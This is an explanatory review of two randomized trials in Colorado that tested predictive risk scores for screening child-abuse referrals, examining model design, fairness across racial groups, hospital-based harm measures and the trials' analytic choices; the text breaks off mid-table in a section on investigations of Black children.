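# Randomized trials of a child-welfare risk score in Colorado

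## What is the Colorado screening tool, and which trial tested which version?

A child-welfare risk score is a number, computed from government records, that ranks children by how likely they are to enter foster care. Some American counties give these scores to the staff who decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, put the national total at about four million reports a year, involving a tenth of American children. Agencies cannot visit every family. In Colorado, a group led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology has built scores for this purpose, and researchers have tested them in two randomized trials.

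The first trial tested the Douglas County Decision Aide (DCDA), which Douglas County introduced in February 2019. Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran the second from November 2020 to March 2022, testing a similar score in another large Colorado county that their paper does not name. The second trial is better known, and accounts of it often place it in Douglas County by mistake.

### From the hotline to the decision

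The process starts with a referral, a report to a child-protection hotline alleging that a child is being abused or neglected. The county can screen the referral in and send an investigator to the family, or screen it out and close it without an investigation. Douglas County is a rich, fast-growing outer suburb of Denver. According to the tool's methodology report, *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019), about four in five of the county's referrals arrive by telephone. Police and schools make nearly half of all referrals, and hospitals, nurses and doctors make fewer than 5%.

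Roughly 85% of referrals went to a RED Team ("Read, Evaluate, Direct"), a group that Colorado's rules require. Each team has at least one child-protection supervisor and two caseworkers, and its members change daily. In Douglas County, two or three teams met each morning to review the previous day's referrals. They followed semi-structured questions about risk and safety, looked up the family's earlier contact with child protection and the courts, and had to reach a consensus. A supervisor then approved the decision, and a second supervisor had to review any plan to screen out a child under six. The other 15% of referrals never reached a team because they didn't meet the conditions for an assessment, concerned a "youth in crisis" whose case went straight to a supervisor, or needed an immediate response.

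Historically, the county screened out only 30% to 40% of referrals. But referrals were rising with the population, and in early 2017 the county asked Vaithianathan's group, the Centre for Social Data Analytics, whether county records could help staff better choose which referrals to screen out.

### How the DCDA produces a score

Vaithianathan led the project, working with staff and contractors of the Centre. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who had worked with Vaithianathan on an earlier tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, advised the team.

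The team assembled 221,519 records of referrals from the Denver metropolitan area and neighbouring Larimer County, dated January 2015 to September 2016. Each record covered one child on one referral, so a call about three siblings produced three records. The methodology report lists Douglas among the counties in this data set, but a later study of the tool describes the training data as excluding it. The team built the model on about 70% of the records and kept the rest to test it.

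The four outcomes considered for prediction were removal from home into foster care within 12 or 24 months, for children whose referrals staff screened in, and a new referral within 12 or 24 months, for those they screened out. The final model predicts removal within 24 months. It excludes 41 race-related predictors, which left 460 candidates. Of these, 218 describe the family's use of public benefits and 155 describe its history with child protection and juvenile justice. The rest cover age and gender, active cases, and the number and roles of the people on the referral. None covers what the caller alleges about the child in the current referral.

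The team tried three methods of turning these predictors into a probability. Logistic regression, the simplest, gives each predictor a weight, adds everything up, and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₄₆₀x₄₆₀))

Here each x is a predictor and each b is its weight. With 460 weights to set, a model can easily fit coincidences in the old data that will not recur. LASSO is a version of the method that guards against this by minimizing the prediction error plus a penalty, which is a constant λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. A predictor gets a weight of exactly zero and drops out if including it would not reduce the error by more than it adds to the penalty. The other two methods, random forest and XGBoost, combine the results of many decision trees, which random forest grows independently and XGBoost adds one at a time.

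XGBoost had the highest AUC, which is the probability that a model ranks a random child who is later removed above a random child who is not (0.5 is chance). It also placed more of the actual removals in the top tenth of its scores. The team still chose LASSO for the DCDA, giving up some accuracy because LASSO was easier to deploy and interpret. The AUC of 0.76 that Grimon and Mills report is for the later model in the county they studied, not the DCDA, though it is sometimes a useful guide to what such a model can do.

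Staff see a score from 1 to 20 rather than the raw probability. The lowest-risk 5% of referrals across greater Denver get a 1 and the highest-risk 5% get a 20. Each referral gets the highest score of any child on it. Douglas County's scores cluster at the low end because its families are typically at lower risk than those elsewhere in the region. At the time of the trial, only about 35% of children with a score of 20 were removed from their homes within two years. For scores below 9, the figure was under 5%.

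To see how staff had screened calls without the tool, the developers scored Douglas County calls from January 2016 to April 2017. Staff had screened in 46% of children with a score of 1, and only 0.3% of those children entered foster care within two years. They had screened out over 40% of children with a score of 20, and 27% of that group were referred again and entered foster care within two years. Vaithianathan and colleagues call both screening rates excessive. They assume that the score is the right standard for these decisions, but it is not the legal standard. Grimon and Mills point out that Colorado requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse even for a family with no history, while a family with a long history should not be investigated if the new allegation does not amount to abuse or neglect. Still, legal thresholds alone seem unlikely to explain why staff closed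 referrals for a group in which more than a quarter of the children later entered care.

### Does removal measure harm?

Removal is something an agency does. It is an imperfect record of what a child suffered, since some badly hurt children never come to the agency's notice and some removals may have been unnecessary. A model that predicts removals well will therefore also reproduce whatever habits or prejudices went into them. The large share of predictors about public benefits sharpens the worry, because a family that never needed benefits leaves no such trail. (How much weight those predictors carry in the final model is another matter, since LASSO discards many candidates.)

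The developers first point to calibration, meaning that children with the same score should face the same chance of removal whatever their group. In the Denver test data, they found that removal rates at each score were the same for Black and Hispanic children as for others, and very similar across age groups and between boys and girls. This does not answer the objection, because if caseworkers had been too quick to remove children from some families, a well-calibrated model would predict those excess removals too.

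The developers also checked the score against a more relevant outcome. They searched the state's child-welfare records for severe, near-fatal or fatal incidents that occurred more than 60 days after a child's scored referral. The gap was meant to exclude incidents that were part of the same episode as the referral. They found 432 children with such incidents, who had 957 earlier referrals in total. About 27% of these children had scored 19 or 20 at some point, the top tenth of the scale. More than half had reached the top quarter, and 5.8% were in the bottom quarter. For fatal and near-fatal incidents alone, about 31% had scored in the top tenth.

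These figures slightly overstate the tool's accuracy. Where a child had several earlier referrals, the developers counted the highest score, and these children averaged 2.2 referrals each. If scores were random for each referral, up to 21% of the children would have landed in the top tenth at least once. Chance alone would therefore produce between 10% and 21%, so the tool's 27% is still better than chance, but by less than a comparison with 10% suggests. The incidents also come from the agency's own findings, so they are not fully independent of its judgment, although the agency has less discretion in recording a death than in deciding on a removal.

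The results by group are more troubling. Overall, children who at some stage scored 17 or higher were 3.9 times as likely as the rest to have a later fatal or near-fatal incident:

| Group | Relative risk after a score of 17–20 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All children | 3.9 | 2.64–5.76 |
| Black | 1.40 | 0.51–3.87 |
| Non-Black, race recorded | 3.82 | 2.49–5.87 |
| Hispanic | 5.63 | 3.17–10.0 |
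| Non-Hispanic, race recorded | 1.52 | 0.82–2.82 |

Vaithianathan and colleagues conclude that the tool "picks up elevated severe harm for each of the sub-groups", while warning that it looks less sensitive for Black children. The claim about every sub-group is too strong. For Black children, the interval runs from half the risk to almost four times the risk, so the data do not establish that a high score is related to severe harm. The report also describes the intervals as overlapping across all racial groups, but the Hispanic and non-Hispanic intervals overlap only if the non-Hispanic group includes children whose race is missing from the records. The check supports the score as a signal of serious danger for children in general and for Hispanic children in particular, but whether it works for Black children was still unknown when the county began using the tool.

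### Fitting the score into the meeting

About three months before launch, the developers held mock RED Team meetings in which caseworkers, supervisors and managers reviewed recent calls. The staff made a decision, saw the score, and discussed whether to change it. Then they learned what the real team had decided and what had happened to the family since. The staff strongly agreed that the score helped them look past the details of the allegation and consider the family's history.

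The county still had to decide when to show teams the score. Showing it early could save time and might keep a team from looking only for evidence that fitted its first impression, but staff worried that a team that saw a high score at the start would screen the referral in without further thought. The county ran a four-week test on live referrals. In the first part, teams saw the score before any discussion. In the second, they saw it only after they had reviewed the case and made a preliminary decision. The county chose the second arrangement.

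There was considerable debate about whether investigators should see the score. Without it, an investigator sent to a family over an allegation that looked innocuous might not understand why, and might miss the chance to offer help. But knowing the score could also influence how they interpreted what they saw in the home. The county withheld the score from investigators and tried not to assign a case to anyone who had sat on the RED Team for that referral.

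Staff never had to follow the score, and their three-hour training stressed this. There was still some pressure to screen in referrals with high scores, because the protocol called for the intake manager and an administrator to review any that a team wanted to screen out. The tool relied on a nightly matching of records, so the score arrived the day after the call, too late to inform urgent responses.

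### Two counties, two trials

The methodology report names Christopher Wildeman and Maria Fitzpatrick, then both at Cornell University, as the independent evaluators of the DCDA. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the trial by Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Wildeman is the Douglas County trial. Grimon and Mills list Douglas County as an earlier site of a similar tool and say the Fitzpatrick trial took place in "a different child protection agency". The programme for *Decision-Making in Child Protective Services*, a 2024 American Economic Association conference session, lists the two trials as separate papers by separate teams.

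The county descriptions also differ. Douglas County had the seventh-highest median household income in the nation and about 40 staff who rotated through its teams. The Grimon–Mills county had an income about 15% above the national average and a pool of about 170 workers.

| | Douglas County trial | Grimon–Mills trial |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | From February 2019, for a year | November 2020 to March 2022 |
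| Evaluators | Fitzpatrick, Sadowski, Wildeman | Grimon, Mills |
| Training data | About 220,000 records, 2015–2016 | About 500,000 records, 2010–2014 |
| Unit of randomization | A RED Team, each day | A household, for the whole trial |
| When the team saw the score | After a preliminary decision | After hearing the allegation, before deciding |
| Usual share screened in | 60–70% | About 30% |

The year-long schedule for Douglas County comes from the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*, a summary of the project. The last two rows of the table matter most for anyone tempted to pool the results. A county that already investigates most referrals has less room to catch children it would have missed, and a score that arrives after a team has made up its mind is a different intervention from one that arrives before. (Colorado no longer has the only randomized evidence,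 either: Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, evaluated a score on 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County.)

### What happened in Douglas County

Each morning an administrator used an online randomizer to decide which RED Teams would see scores that day. The other teams worked as usual. According to the American Economic Association session's abstract, the evaluators wanted to know whether the tool changed investigation decisions, the time those decisions took, and later referrals and foster-care placements.

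The effects on decisions were small. Grimon and Mills report slightly shorter discussions and "some change in investigation rates". Eiermann and colleagues, two of whom ran the trial with Fitzpatrick, report that teams with the score were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk cases and no less likely to screen out low-risk ones. They suggest that staff feared missing a child in danger more than making an unnecessary visit.

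The trial provides very little evidence about what happened to the children afterwards. Grimon and Mills attribute its lack of statistical power to COVID-19 and the method of randomization. If the trial kept to its one-year schedule, it ended around the start of the pandemic, so the disruption would have mainly affected the follow-up period, when schools closed and fewer teachers could report concerns.

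A team was chosen at random each day, so a family was randomized again with each new referral. If the odds were even each time, a family with one referral would have a 50% chance of a scored decision, a family with two would have a 75% chance of at least one, and a family with three would have an 87.5% chance. Most referrals concern families who have been referred before, so many families who started in the control group would have had a scored decision later, which shrinks any difference between the groups. Sorting families by whether they ever had a score would not fix this, because families with more referrals, who are probably in more trouble, would be overrepresented in the scored group. The problem does not affect the result for the screening decision itself, which the team made on the day it was chosen.

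Transcripts of RED Team meetings may help explain why the score changed so little. The evaluators had arranged to film the meetings, and Eiermann and colleagues analysed verbatim transcripts of 41 of them, covering 207 referrals. Some of the teams had the score and some did not. Teams spent about 12 minutes on a referral on average, with less than three minutes on the initial deliberation and most of the rest on reading the family's history and the new report.

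Staff paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly ignored the middle of the scale. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". The screen also showed the percentage of children removed at each score, which might have helped, but the teams discussed only the 1–20 score. When the score agreed with their decision, they noted it and moved on.

When the score differed from their own judgment, staff usually explained the difference away. They correctly argued that the score relied on old history and could not account for a recent divorce or the injury described in the current report, because the model had no access to such details. But they also made guesses. For example, they assumed that a parent's criminal record had raised a score, though the DCDA did not use parental criminal records. Some admitted that they had not read the training materials. One team screened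 out a child with a score of 19, reasoning that the family's problems were in the past and child protection had already looked into them.

The study also tested for a statistical association between the scores and screening decisions and found none (coefficient −0.02 per point, standard error 0.04), but the estimate is imprecise. A ten-point rise in the score could go with anything from a fall of about 60% in the odds of an investigation to a rise of about 80%. The transcripts are more persuasive evidence, although they come from the tool's early months and from people who knew that researchers were filming them.

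In all the recorded meetings, Eiermann and colleagues found two cases in which a high score changed the outcome. In one, a team had decided to screen out an allegation of physical abuse that lacked crucial details, but reconsidered after seeing a score of 16 because nobody could rule out that the child's cuts were deliberate. In the other, which involved alleged sexual abuse, the team had planned to close the referral because the child already had another one open. After seeing a score of 20, they contacted the colleagues handling the open referral and proposed a single investigation of both. Both changes were toward investigating, as was the small effect in the trial.

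## Did access to the score reduce harm to children?

In Douglas County, families were randomized again with each new referral, so the evaluators could learn little about what happened to children over time. Grimon and Mills avoided this problem by keeping each household in one group throughout, so if a control family was referred four times, all four decisions were made without a score. Families in child protection often split and recombine, so in practice the researchers randomized mothers and assigned children to their mother's group.

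After hearing the allegation, a team could look up the referral in the tool, which showed either a score for each child or no score, so staff who looked knew which group the family was in. Managers encouraged staff to look but did not require it, and teams recorded a score in at least 73% of the cases where one was available. The results below are intent-to-treat effects, which measure the effect of making the score available whether or not anyone looked. If the score mattered only when a team recorded it, the effect in those cases would be about 37% larger (1 ÷ 0.73).

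Like the Douglas County Decision Aide, the tool predicted removal rather than harm. Grimon and Mills checked whether its scores also tracked harm, using control children whose scores no team had seen. Those with higher scores later had more of the hospital visits associated with maltreatment.

### The children and their hospital records

The county received referrals about 7,723 children during the 17 months of the trial. Grimon and Mills scored and randomized 6,852 of them and analysed 4,681, from 2,832 referrals. The largest exclusions were 836 children whose referrals did not go to a normal team meeting and 603 who had a household member already in the trial. An earlier analysis included 544 children whose referrals went to overflow meetings, where staff did not use the tool. Excluding them is reasonable, but the researchers did so only after tracing an odd result about screening to this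 group.

The average child was ten and a half years old, and about three-quarters of the children had at least one allegation of neglect. Grimon and Mills used name, date of birth and gender to link the children to emergency-room and inpatient records from every hospital in the state, from January 2020 to June 2022. Statewide records matter because troubled families move, and 14% of the matched visits took place outside the county.

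Unlike removals, these records come from outside the agency. But they miss any abuse or neglect that never leads to a hospital visit, and they include many ordinary accidents.

### How the harm index works

The harm index combines several kinds of visit into one number per child. The January 2025 version of the paper used five:

- high-priority visits (emergency, urgent or trauma)
- visits involving any injury
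- emergency visits that good routine care might have prevented, such as some for asthma
- visits with a code for intentional injury, which covers both assault and self-harm
- visits with a diagnostic code for maltreatment

The February 2026 version uses six counts. The method is the same. Counting starts 30 days after randomization, because an investigation can itself send a child to a doctor for an untreated condition. For each kind of visit, Grimon and Mills subtract the control group's average from the child's count and divide by the control group's standard deviation:

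z = (child's count − control average) / control standard deviation

They then average the z values and rescale the result so that the control group has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A lower number is better.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare events a lot of weight. The 2025 data had only 13 visits with a maltreatment code per 1,000 control children. If no child had more than one, a single such visit would put a child almost nine standard deviations above average on that component, while one extra high-priority visit would move a child by about one standard deviation at most. This weighting seems right for an index of maltreatment, but it means a few children can move the average. The components also overlap. A child who arrives at an emergency room with an arm broken in an assault adds to at least three of them.

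### The main results

Access to the score lowered the index by 0.050 standard deviations (p = 0.046) in the 2026 version. The 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 0.10 to almost zero. Children in foster care scored about half a standard deviation higher on the index than other children, so the estimated effect is about a tenth of that gap.

Visits involving an injury fell by 0.034 per child, from a control average of 0.166. This is the 21% reduction that Grimon and Mills highlight, but at p = 0.068 it misses the usual threshold for significance. The largest proportional change was at the extreme. The share of children in the top 1% of the harm index fell by 0.88 percentage points from 1.5%, or by about 60%. (The paper's conclusion still gives "two thirds", which fits the 2025 estimate better.)

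The control group had 2,098 children, and the group with access to the score had 2,583. At the control group's rates, those 2,583 children would have had about 429 injury visits, and 39 of them would have been in the top 1%.

| Among 2,583 children with access | Expected without the score | Estimated reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury visits | 429 | 88 | 182 fewer to 6 more |
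| Children in the top 1% of harm | 39 | 23 | 7 to 38 fewer |

The confidence interval for injuries was calculated from the p-value. The interval for the top 1% is slightly too narrow because it was calculated as if children's outcomes were independent, and siblings tend to have similar outcomes.

The result in the second row is more impressive, but it depends on very few children. The top 1% of 4,681 is 47 children, and the rates imply that about 31 were in the control group and 16 in the treatment group. In the 2025 data, these children's harm scores ranged from 2.6 to 29 standard deviations above the mean, and the median child had a high-priority hospital visit every three months. If such children average about six standard deviations above the mean, having fewer of them in the treatment group would be enough to produce the entire 0.050 effect.

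Grimon and Mills note that most children with an explicit maltreatment code fell in this top 1%, and suggest that the score may therefore have reduced maltreatment. This reasoning is partly circular, because the index weights these rare codes so heavily that a child with one will nearly always rank near the top.

Grimon and Mills's cost-benefit calculation has a related problem. It treats a drop of about 20 children in the extreme group as 20 children spared maltreatment, though a child can fall outside the top 1% and still have been badly hurt. Assuming that each case of maltreatment costs the public at least $62,500, they compare savings of $1.25 million with the roughly $280,000 it took to build and run the tool for two years. They concede that many of the children may already have been victims, and point out that the tool would pay for itself even if only a quarter of the savings were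 real. That is narrowly true on the central estimate, where a quarter of the savings is about $310,000. At the low end of the interval above, with seven children, a quarter would be about $110,000, less than the tool cost.

### Why 29% became 21%

In the January 2025 version, Grimon and Mills reported that injuries fell by 29%. That figure came from 3,431 children first referred in the first year of the trial, all of whom had at least eight months of hospital records afterwards. The 2026 figure comes from all 4,681 children.

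There was a reason to use the smaller sample. Children who entered the trial near its end had only about three months of records, and on 30 March 2022 the county made scores available for everyone, including the control group. For much of these children's follow-up, then, scores were available for both groups. But the researchers had not included this restriction when they registered the trial, and they write that they "had not thought about" the issue at that point. Including everyone is closer to the original plan, so the lower figure is the better one to quote.

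Including the added children shrank the estimated reduction from 0.060 visits per child to 0.034. If the score had made no difference to them, the reduction would have shrunk only to about 0.044. Unless the two versions count injuries differently, late entrants in the group with access to the score had somewhat more injuries than those in the group without it. This could easily be chance, given so few months of records, but it is a reason not to assume that longer follow-up would have raised the 21% figure.

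The full-sample estimate for the composite index is nearly the same in the 2025 and 2026 versions, but only the 2026 estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level. The estimate was −0.049 (standard error 0.026, p ≈ 0.06) in 2025 and −0.050 (p = 0.046) in 2026.

### Which kinds of visit fell?

The 2025 version gives a breakdown for the first-year sample:

| Visits per child | Control average | Effect of access | 95% interval |
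|---|---|---|---|
| High priority | 0.660 | −0.10 | −0.21 to 0.01 |
| Any injury | 0.210 | −0.060 | −0.107 to −0.013 |
| Preventable emergency | 0.168 | −0.020 | −0.063 to 0.023 |
| Intentional injury | 0.020 | −0.0072 | −0.0164 to 0.0020 |
| Maltreatment code | 0.013 | −0.0014 | −0.0098 to 0.0070 |

All five estimates point toward less harm, which is mildly reassuring, but the categories overlap, so these are not five independent pieces of evidence. The most direct measure, the maltreatment code, hardly changed, and its interval runs from a fall of three-quarters to a rise of half. Doctors use the code so rarely that a trial of this size could not have determined whether access to the score affected it. A broader set of codes that practitioners regard as suggestive of maltreatment fell by 36% among children under ten, but this estimate was also too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

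In the 2026 version, Grimon and Mills also split the children by whether they had a hospital visit of the relevant kinds in the 180 days before the referral. Access to the score lowered the harm index by around 0.31 standard deviations for the roughly 16% who did, and had almost no effect (−0.001) for the other 84%. The average effect therefore comes almost entirely from about 735 children whose recent hospital visits the teams did not directly observe.

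The researchers regard a recent visit as one sign of a complex case, and they found similar patterns for referrals with long discussions or notes that expressed uncertainty. They think the score spared staff some of the work of piecing together a family's history and let them give more attention to hard cases. That is plausible, but another possible explanation is that children who rarely go to hospital have little measured harm to reduce. The researchers had registered a plan to compare effects across risk scores, so this split is better treated as a hypothesis to test than as a finding.

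### Re-referrals and removals

The agency's own records show much less evidence of a benefit. Among control children, 61% were referred again. Access to the score lowered that share by an estimated 1.8 percentage points, with an interval ranging from a 5.7-point decrease to a 2.1-point increase, so a large drop in repeat referrals is unlikely. In the Northampton County trial, by contrast, Baron and colleagues found that access to a score reduced later maltreatment referrals.

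The data are too limited to show whether access to the score affected removals. Only 3.5% of control children entered foster care, and the estimated effect of access was an increase of 0.27 percentage points. The interval runs from a decrease of about a third to an increase of about a half, relative to the control group's rate. Even a clear change would have been hard to interpret, because a removal can mean either that a child was in danger or that the agency stepped in before something worse happened.

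### How much did the researchers decide in advance?

The AEA RCT Registry (2020), where economists record their plans for randomized trials, has an August 2020 entry for this one. Its long list of primary outcomes includes the number of characters staff typed in their notes, investigation rates, services, re-referrals, removals, truancy and test scores. For hospital and Medicaid claims alone, the entry lists eight outcomes at seven time points each, or 56 comparisons. Across that many comparisons, two or three would on average reach p < 0.05 even if the score had no effect.

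Combining outcomes into an index addresses this problem well because it replaces many tests with one. But it works best when researchers define the index before they see the data, and Grimon and Mills did not. In September 2022, six months after the trial ended, they added a detailed list of hospital outcomes to the registry. They had already presented early findings on staff decisions in *The Effect of an Algorithmic Tool on Child Welfare Decision Making*, a workshop paper from halfway through the trial. But they had only just received the codebooks for the hospital data, not the records, so the list still counts as advance planning for the health results. It includes emergency visits, injuries, preventable visits and maltreatment codes, but not the composite index or the top 1%.

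Grimon and Mills disclose that they did not register an index, and they try to show that the choice of formula does not matter. In the 2025 version, weighting the components differently gave −0.054 instead of −0.061. Using the first principal component, the weighted combination that captures the most variation among the counts, also gave a significant reduction. An index that recorded only whether a child had each kind of visit, not how many, gave −0.056, but this was not significant (standard error 0.037). When they randomly reshuffled the treatment assignments many times, an effect as large as the real one appeared about 4% of the time. These checks make it unlikely that the result is an artefact of one particular formula. They don't address the decision to look at the top 1%, which is a different outcome rather than another way of averaging.

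Two other changes to the plan seem harmless. The researchers had planned to give some teams an explanation of the score, with or without the number, but the agency asked for a simpler comparison of score against no score. They also switched from clustering standard errors by team and day to clustering them by household, which is correct when households are randomized.

### Mistakes in the randomization

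The software that assigned families went wrong twice. Between November 2020 and March 2021, the implementing partner accidentally overwrote some families' assignments. Grimon and Mills excluded the 238 children whose original status was unknown.

The repair in March 2021 created two new problems. When a recombined family included both treated and control children, the system moved all of them to treatment, and 80 children in the sample switched groups this way. The system also began to randomize siblings individually instead of together when no mother was on record. One treated child put all the siblings in treatment, so n siblings stayed in control with probability (1/2)ⁿ. For three siblings, that is one in eight instead of one in two.

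This could bias the results if children in large families differ in how often they are hurt. Assignment was still random among groups of the same size, so the researchers controlled for the number of siblings. The error did not affect the four-fifths of referrals that listed a mother. As an extreme test, the researchers also assigned the lowest possible harm score to every child who switched. The estimate in the first-year sample remained negative but shrank from −0.061 to −0.047 and was no longer significant.

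In a balance test of 19 characteristics, the differences between the groups at the start were no larger than chance would produce in the full sample (p = 0.438). Children who had been to hospital before the trial were slightly less likely to be in the treated group, which matters in a study of hospital visits. But controlling for all 19 characteristics changed the first-year estimate only from −0.061 to −0.056, so this imbalance explains little of the effect.

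### Could something else explain the drop?

Hospital visits could fall without children being any safer if families avoided hospitals for fear of another report to child protection. Grimon and Mills looked at visits that should not depend on maltreatment and found no decline in those for cancer, COVID-19 or less urgent problems. The cancer result provides almost no evidence because only about three control children in 1,000 had such a visit. A better argument against this explanation is that the overall investigation rate did not change, and families often never learned of referrals that staff screened out.

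Treated children might also have gained at the control group's expense, since the county has a limited number of investigators. If so, control children should have fared worse on days when more of the other families had scores. The researchers found no clear sign of this, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out crowding-out as large as the main effect.

### Who ran the trial?

Grimon, at Stockholm University, and Mills, at the University of Notre Dame, did not build the tool, and the Princeton Center for Health and Wellbeing funded their work. They disclose, however, that the trial received support as part of a wider research programme led by Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry also once listed an investigator from Vaithianathan's university, but no longer did by September 2022.

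The Centre for Social Data Analytics, which developed the score, also supplied the scores for the trial and the record of which households were in which group. Nothing suggests that anyone tampered with the assignments, and the researchers describe the errors in detail. The health outcomes came from the Colorado Hospital Association, whose records the developers did not have.

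## Did the score change who was investigated, and how fairly?

In the Grimon–Mills trial, the score predicted later harm, as measured by hospital visits among control children. These children's removals, repeat referrals and the risk that investigators recorded after a home visit also rose with the score. Grimon and Mills found the same pattern within racial, ethnic, gender and income groups. They also found that higher- and lower-scoring children looked much alike when staff had to decide, so staff might need the score to tell them apart. Children with above-median scores consistently had more emergency-room visits, but the lower-scoring children's visits rose to about the same level around the time of a referral.

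Staff who had the score did not investigate more high-scoring children or fewer low-scoring ones. The county investigated about 30% of children whether or not staff had the score, and the estimated effect of access was 0.1 percentage points, give or take four. Even in the control group, the score was only weakly related to the decision to investigate. A regression on non-Black children, who make up 96% of the sample, implies that a child with a score of 20 was only about eight percentage points more likely to be investigated than a child with a score of 1. Access did not strengthen this relationship, and the estimate suggests it may have weakened it slightly.

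An earlier draft reported that access to the score made staff less inclined to investigate as scores rose (p = 0.098). This odd result led the researchers to drop the 544 children from overflow meetings, and without those children it is no longer significant. The researchers had registered both comparisons in the AEA RCT Registry, so the finding of no change comes from planned analyses.

Part of the explanation is that the caller's allegation often matters more to the decision than the family's history, and the score is based only on history. The law and the supply of investigators also limit how much the rate can change. But staff elsewhere have responded to a score as expected. In the Northampton County trial, where supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny, Baron and colleagues found that access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at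 highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest.

### Choosing better without investigating more

Staff can get better at choosing which children to investigate even if the investigation rate at every score stays the same. Suppose 100 children have a score of 18, ten of them are in danger, and staff investigate 30 of the 100 whether or not they see the score. If those 30 include five of the endangered children when staff don't see the score and eight when they do, three more children get help while the investigation rate stays at 30%.

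Because of randomization, the two groups of children faced the same danger on average before staff made any decisions. So if screened-out children later came to less harm in the group with scores, the scores had probably helped staff pick out the children who were safe. In the 2026 version, children screened out at their first referral had a harm index 0.060 standard deviations lower in the group with scores, a difference significant only at the 10% level.

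Grimon and Mills prefer this test because it counts all the harm in the hospital records, including harm that no researcher could have predicted. But it is not independent of their main health result. Screened-out children make up about 70% of the sample, so the fall of 0.060 among them accounts for 0.042 of the overall fall of 0.050. If the overall fall is due to chance, most of the fall among screened-out children is too.

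A child whom staff screen out once may still be investigated later, and scores were also available for later decisions about treated families. The lower harm could therefore come from a useful investigation months later. Grimon and Mills repeated the comparison using only children whom the county never investigated during the trial, and found similar but less precise results, so later investigations are unlikely to explain the whole difference. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the first decision, since staff may have looked at the score each time they decided not to investigate a family. Some screened-out families also received voluntary services, but the researchers found no change in the overall level of these services.

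The agency's own records provide separate evidence. Investigators found an injury on 6.0% of the control children they visited, and access to the score raised this by 5.1 percentage points (95% interval roughly 1 to 9), or about 30 more children. Investigators did not normally see the score, so the most likely reason is that staff sent them to different families. But investigators could have come across the score in the team's notes, and one who knows that a family scored 19 may look harder for bruises. Grimon and Mills heard of no case in which this happened.

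Two details make the injury result harder to interpret. Only a fifth of the additional injuries were of familiar kinds such as bruises, burns, cuts and fractures. The test also covers only 1,065 children, although the county investigated roughly 1,415 in the full sample. Among children first referred in the trial's first year, the county investigated almost exactly 1,065, so the estimate probably leaves out the later entrants whose inclusion shrank the effect on hospital injuries.

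The other two tests, reported in the 2025 version for the first-year sample, use information about children from before the decision. One compares an index of prior harm, based on hospital visits in the previous 180 days, among children with scores of 16 to 20. Without the score, the children whom staff chose to investigate had an average index 0.22 standard deviations lower than those they screened out. With the score, the two groups were about equal. Access to the score therefore seems to have removed a perverse pattern without leading staff to favor investigating the children with the worst records. The change is significant only at the 10% level and appeared only in this quarter of the sample. The researchers say that prior harm was too rare in the other three-quarters to detect an effect.

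For the last test, Grimon and Mills built a model that predicts a child's future harm index from family history, earlier hospital visits, demographics and basic facts about the referral. They predicted each control child's harm from data that excluded that child, so the child's own outcome could not affect the prediction. Access to the score widened the gap in predicted harm between investigated and screened-out children by 0.116 standard deviations (standard error 0.044). This result has the strongest statistical support of the four, although the model predicts harm poorly.

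The researchers also report a check that gives only limited support to their view that better targeting reduces harm. They drew a thousand random subsamples and found that where harm among screened-out children fell by one standard deviation, overall harm fell by 0.66. But screened-out children are about 69% of the first-year sample, so a chance fall of one standard deviation among them would lower the overall average by about 0.69 even if targeting had no effect on anyone. The injury and predicted-harm results are better reasons to think that staff chose differently.

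### What staff wrote in their notes

Grimon and Mills propose that the score reduced the noise in how staff perceive risk. In their model, a team combines what it believes about the average child with what it has learned about this one:

estimated risk = (1 − γ) × average risk + γ × signal

The signal is the child's true risk plus random error. The weight γ is the variance of true risk divided by the sum of the true-risk and error variances. If the two variances are equal, γ is 1/2, and a team that sees a signal of 20 where the average is 10 will estimate the risk at 15. Halving the error variance raises γ to 2/3 and the estimate to about 16.7. A below-average signal lowers the estimate in the same way. The score can have this effect even if it doesn't tell staff which child to investigate, as long as it frees their attention for the new allegation.

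The notes that teams typed during their meetings give this some support. When teams had access to the score, the share of children whose notes mentioned siblings or custody rose by 4.1 percentage points from 59% (p = 0.059). The share whose notes included words about time, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate", rose by 4.3 points from 65% (p = 0.039). Both changes fit the tool's design, because it displayed a score for every child on the referral and summarized only the past.

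But the researchers chose these word lists after the trial. They hadn't known when they registered it that they would get the notes. Two broader searches of the text, one for distinctive phrases and one for topics, had found no pattern. The first result could also come partly from recording the scores, since a note-taker who writes down scores for three children has an extra reason to write "older child" or "sibling". And a team that types "prior" more often doesn't necessarily understand the family's past any better.

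The larger benefits in hard cases also fit this explanation. In the 2025 version, access to the score lowered the harm index by about 0.135 standard deviations among the 52% of children whose notes contained a question mark or a word such as "unclear", and had no measurable effect among the others. The reduction was about 0.12 for the roughly one quarter of children whose cases took at least 15 minutes to discuss, and 0.02 for the rest. Access did not change how often staff expressed uncertainty or had long discussions, which makes these comparisons more credible. Still, a question mark is a crude sign of a complex case, and both groups of hard cases, like the children with recent hospital visits, had more harm to reduce.

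Any number on the screen might also have prompted staff to think about a family's history. Grimon and Mills looked at the 11% of the treatment group for whom staff tried to find the score and failed. These children showed no reduction in harm compared with the control group, as one would expect if the score itself mattered. But the estimate is too imprecise to settle the question, because its interval also includes a reduction as large as the trial's main effect. The researchers never randomly varied what staff paid attention to, so it remains an inference that the score made children safer by changing what staff paid attention to.

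### Investigations of Black children

Without the score, staff were 19 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than another child with the same score. Grimon and Mills found no such gap for Hispanic children, girls or children in families receiving food stamps. Their regression implies the following investigation rates:

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
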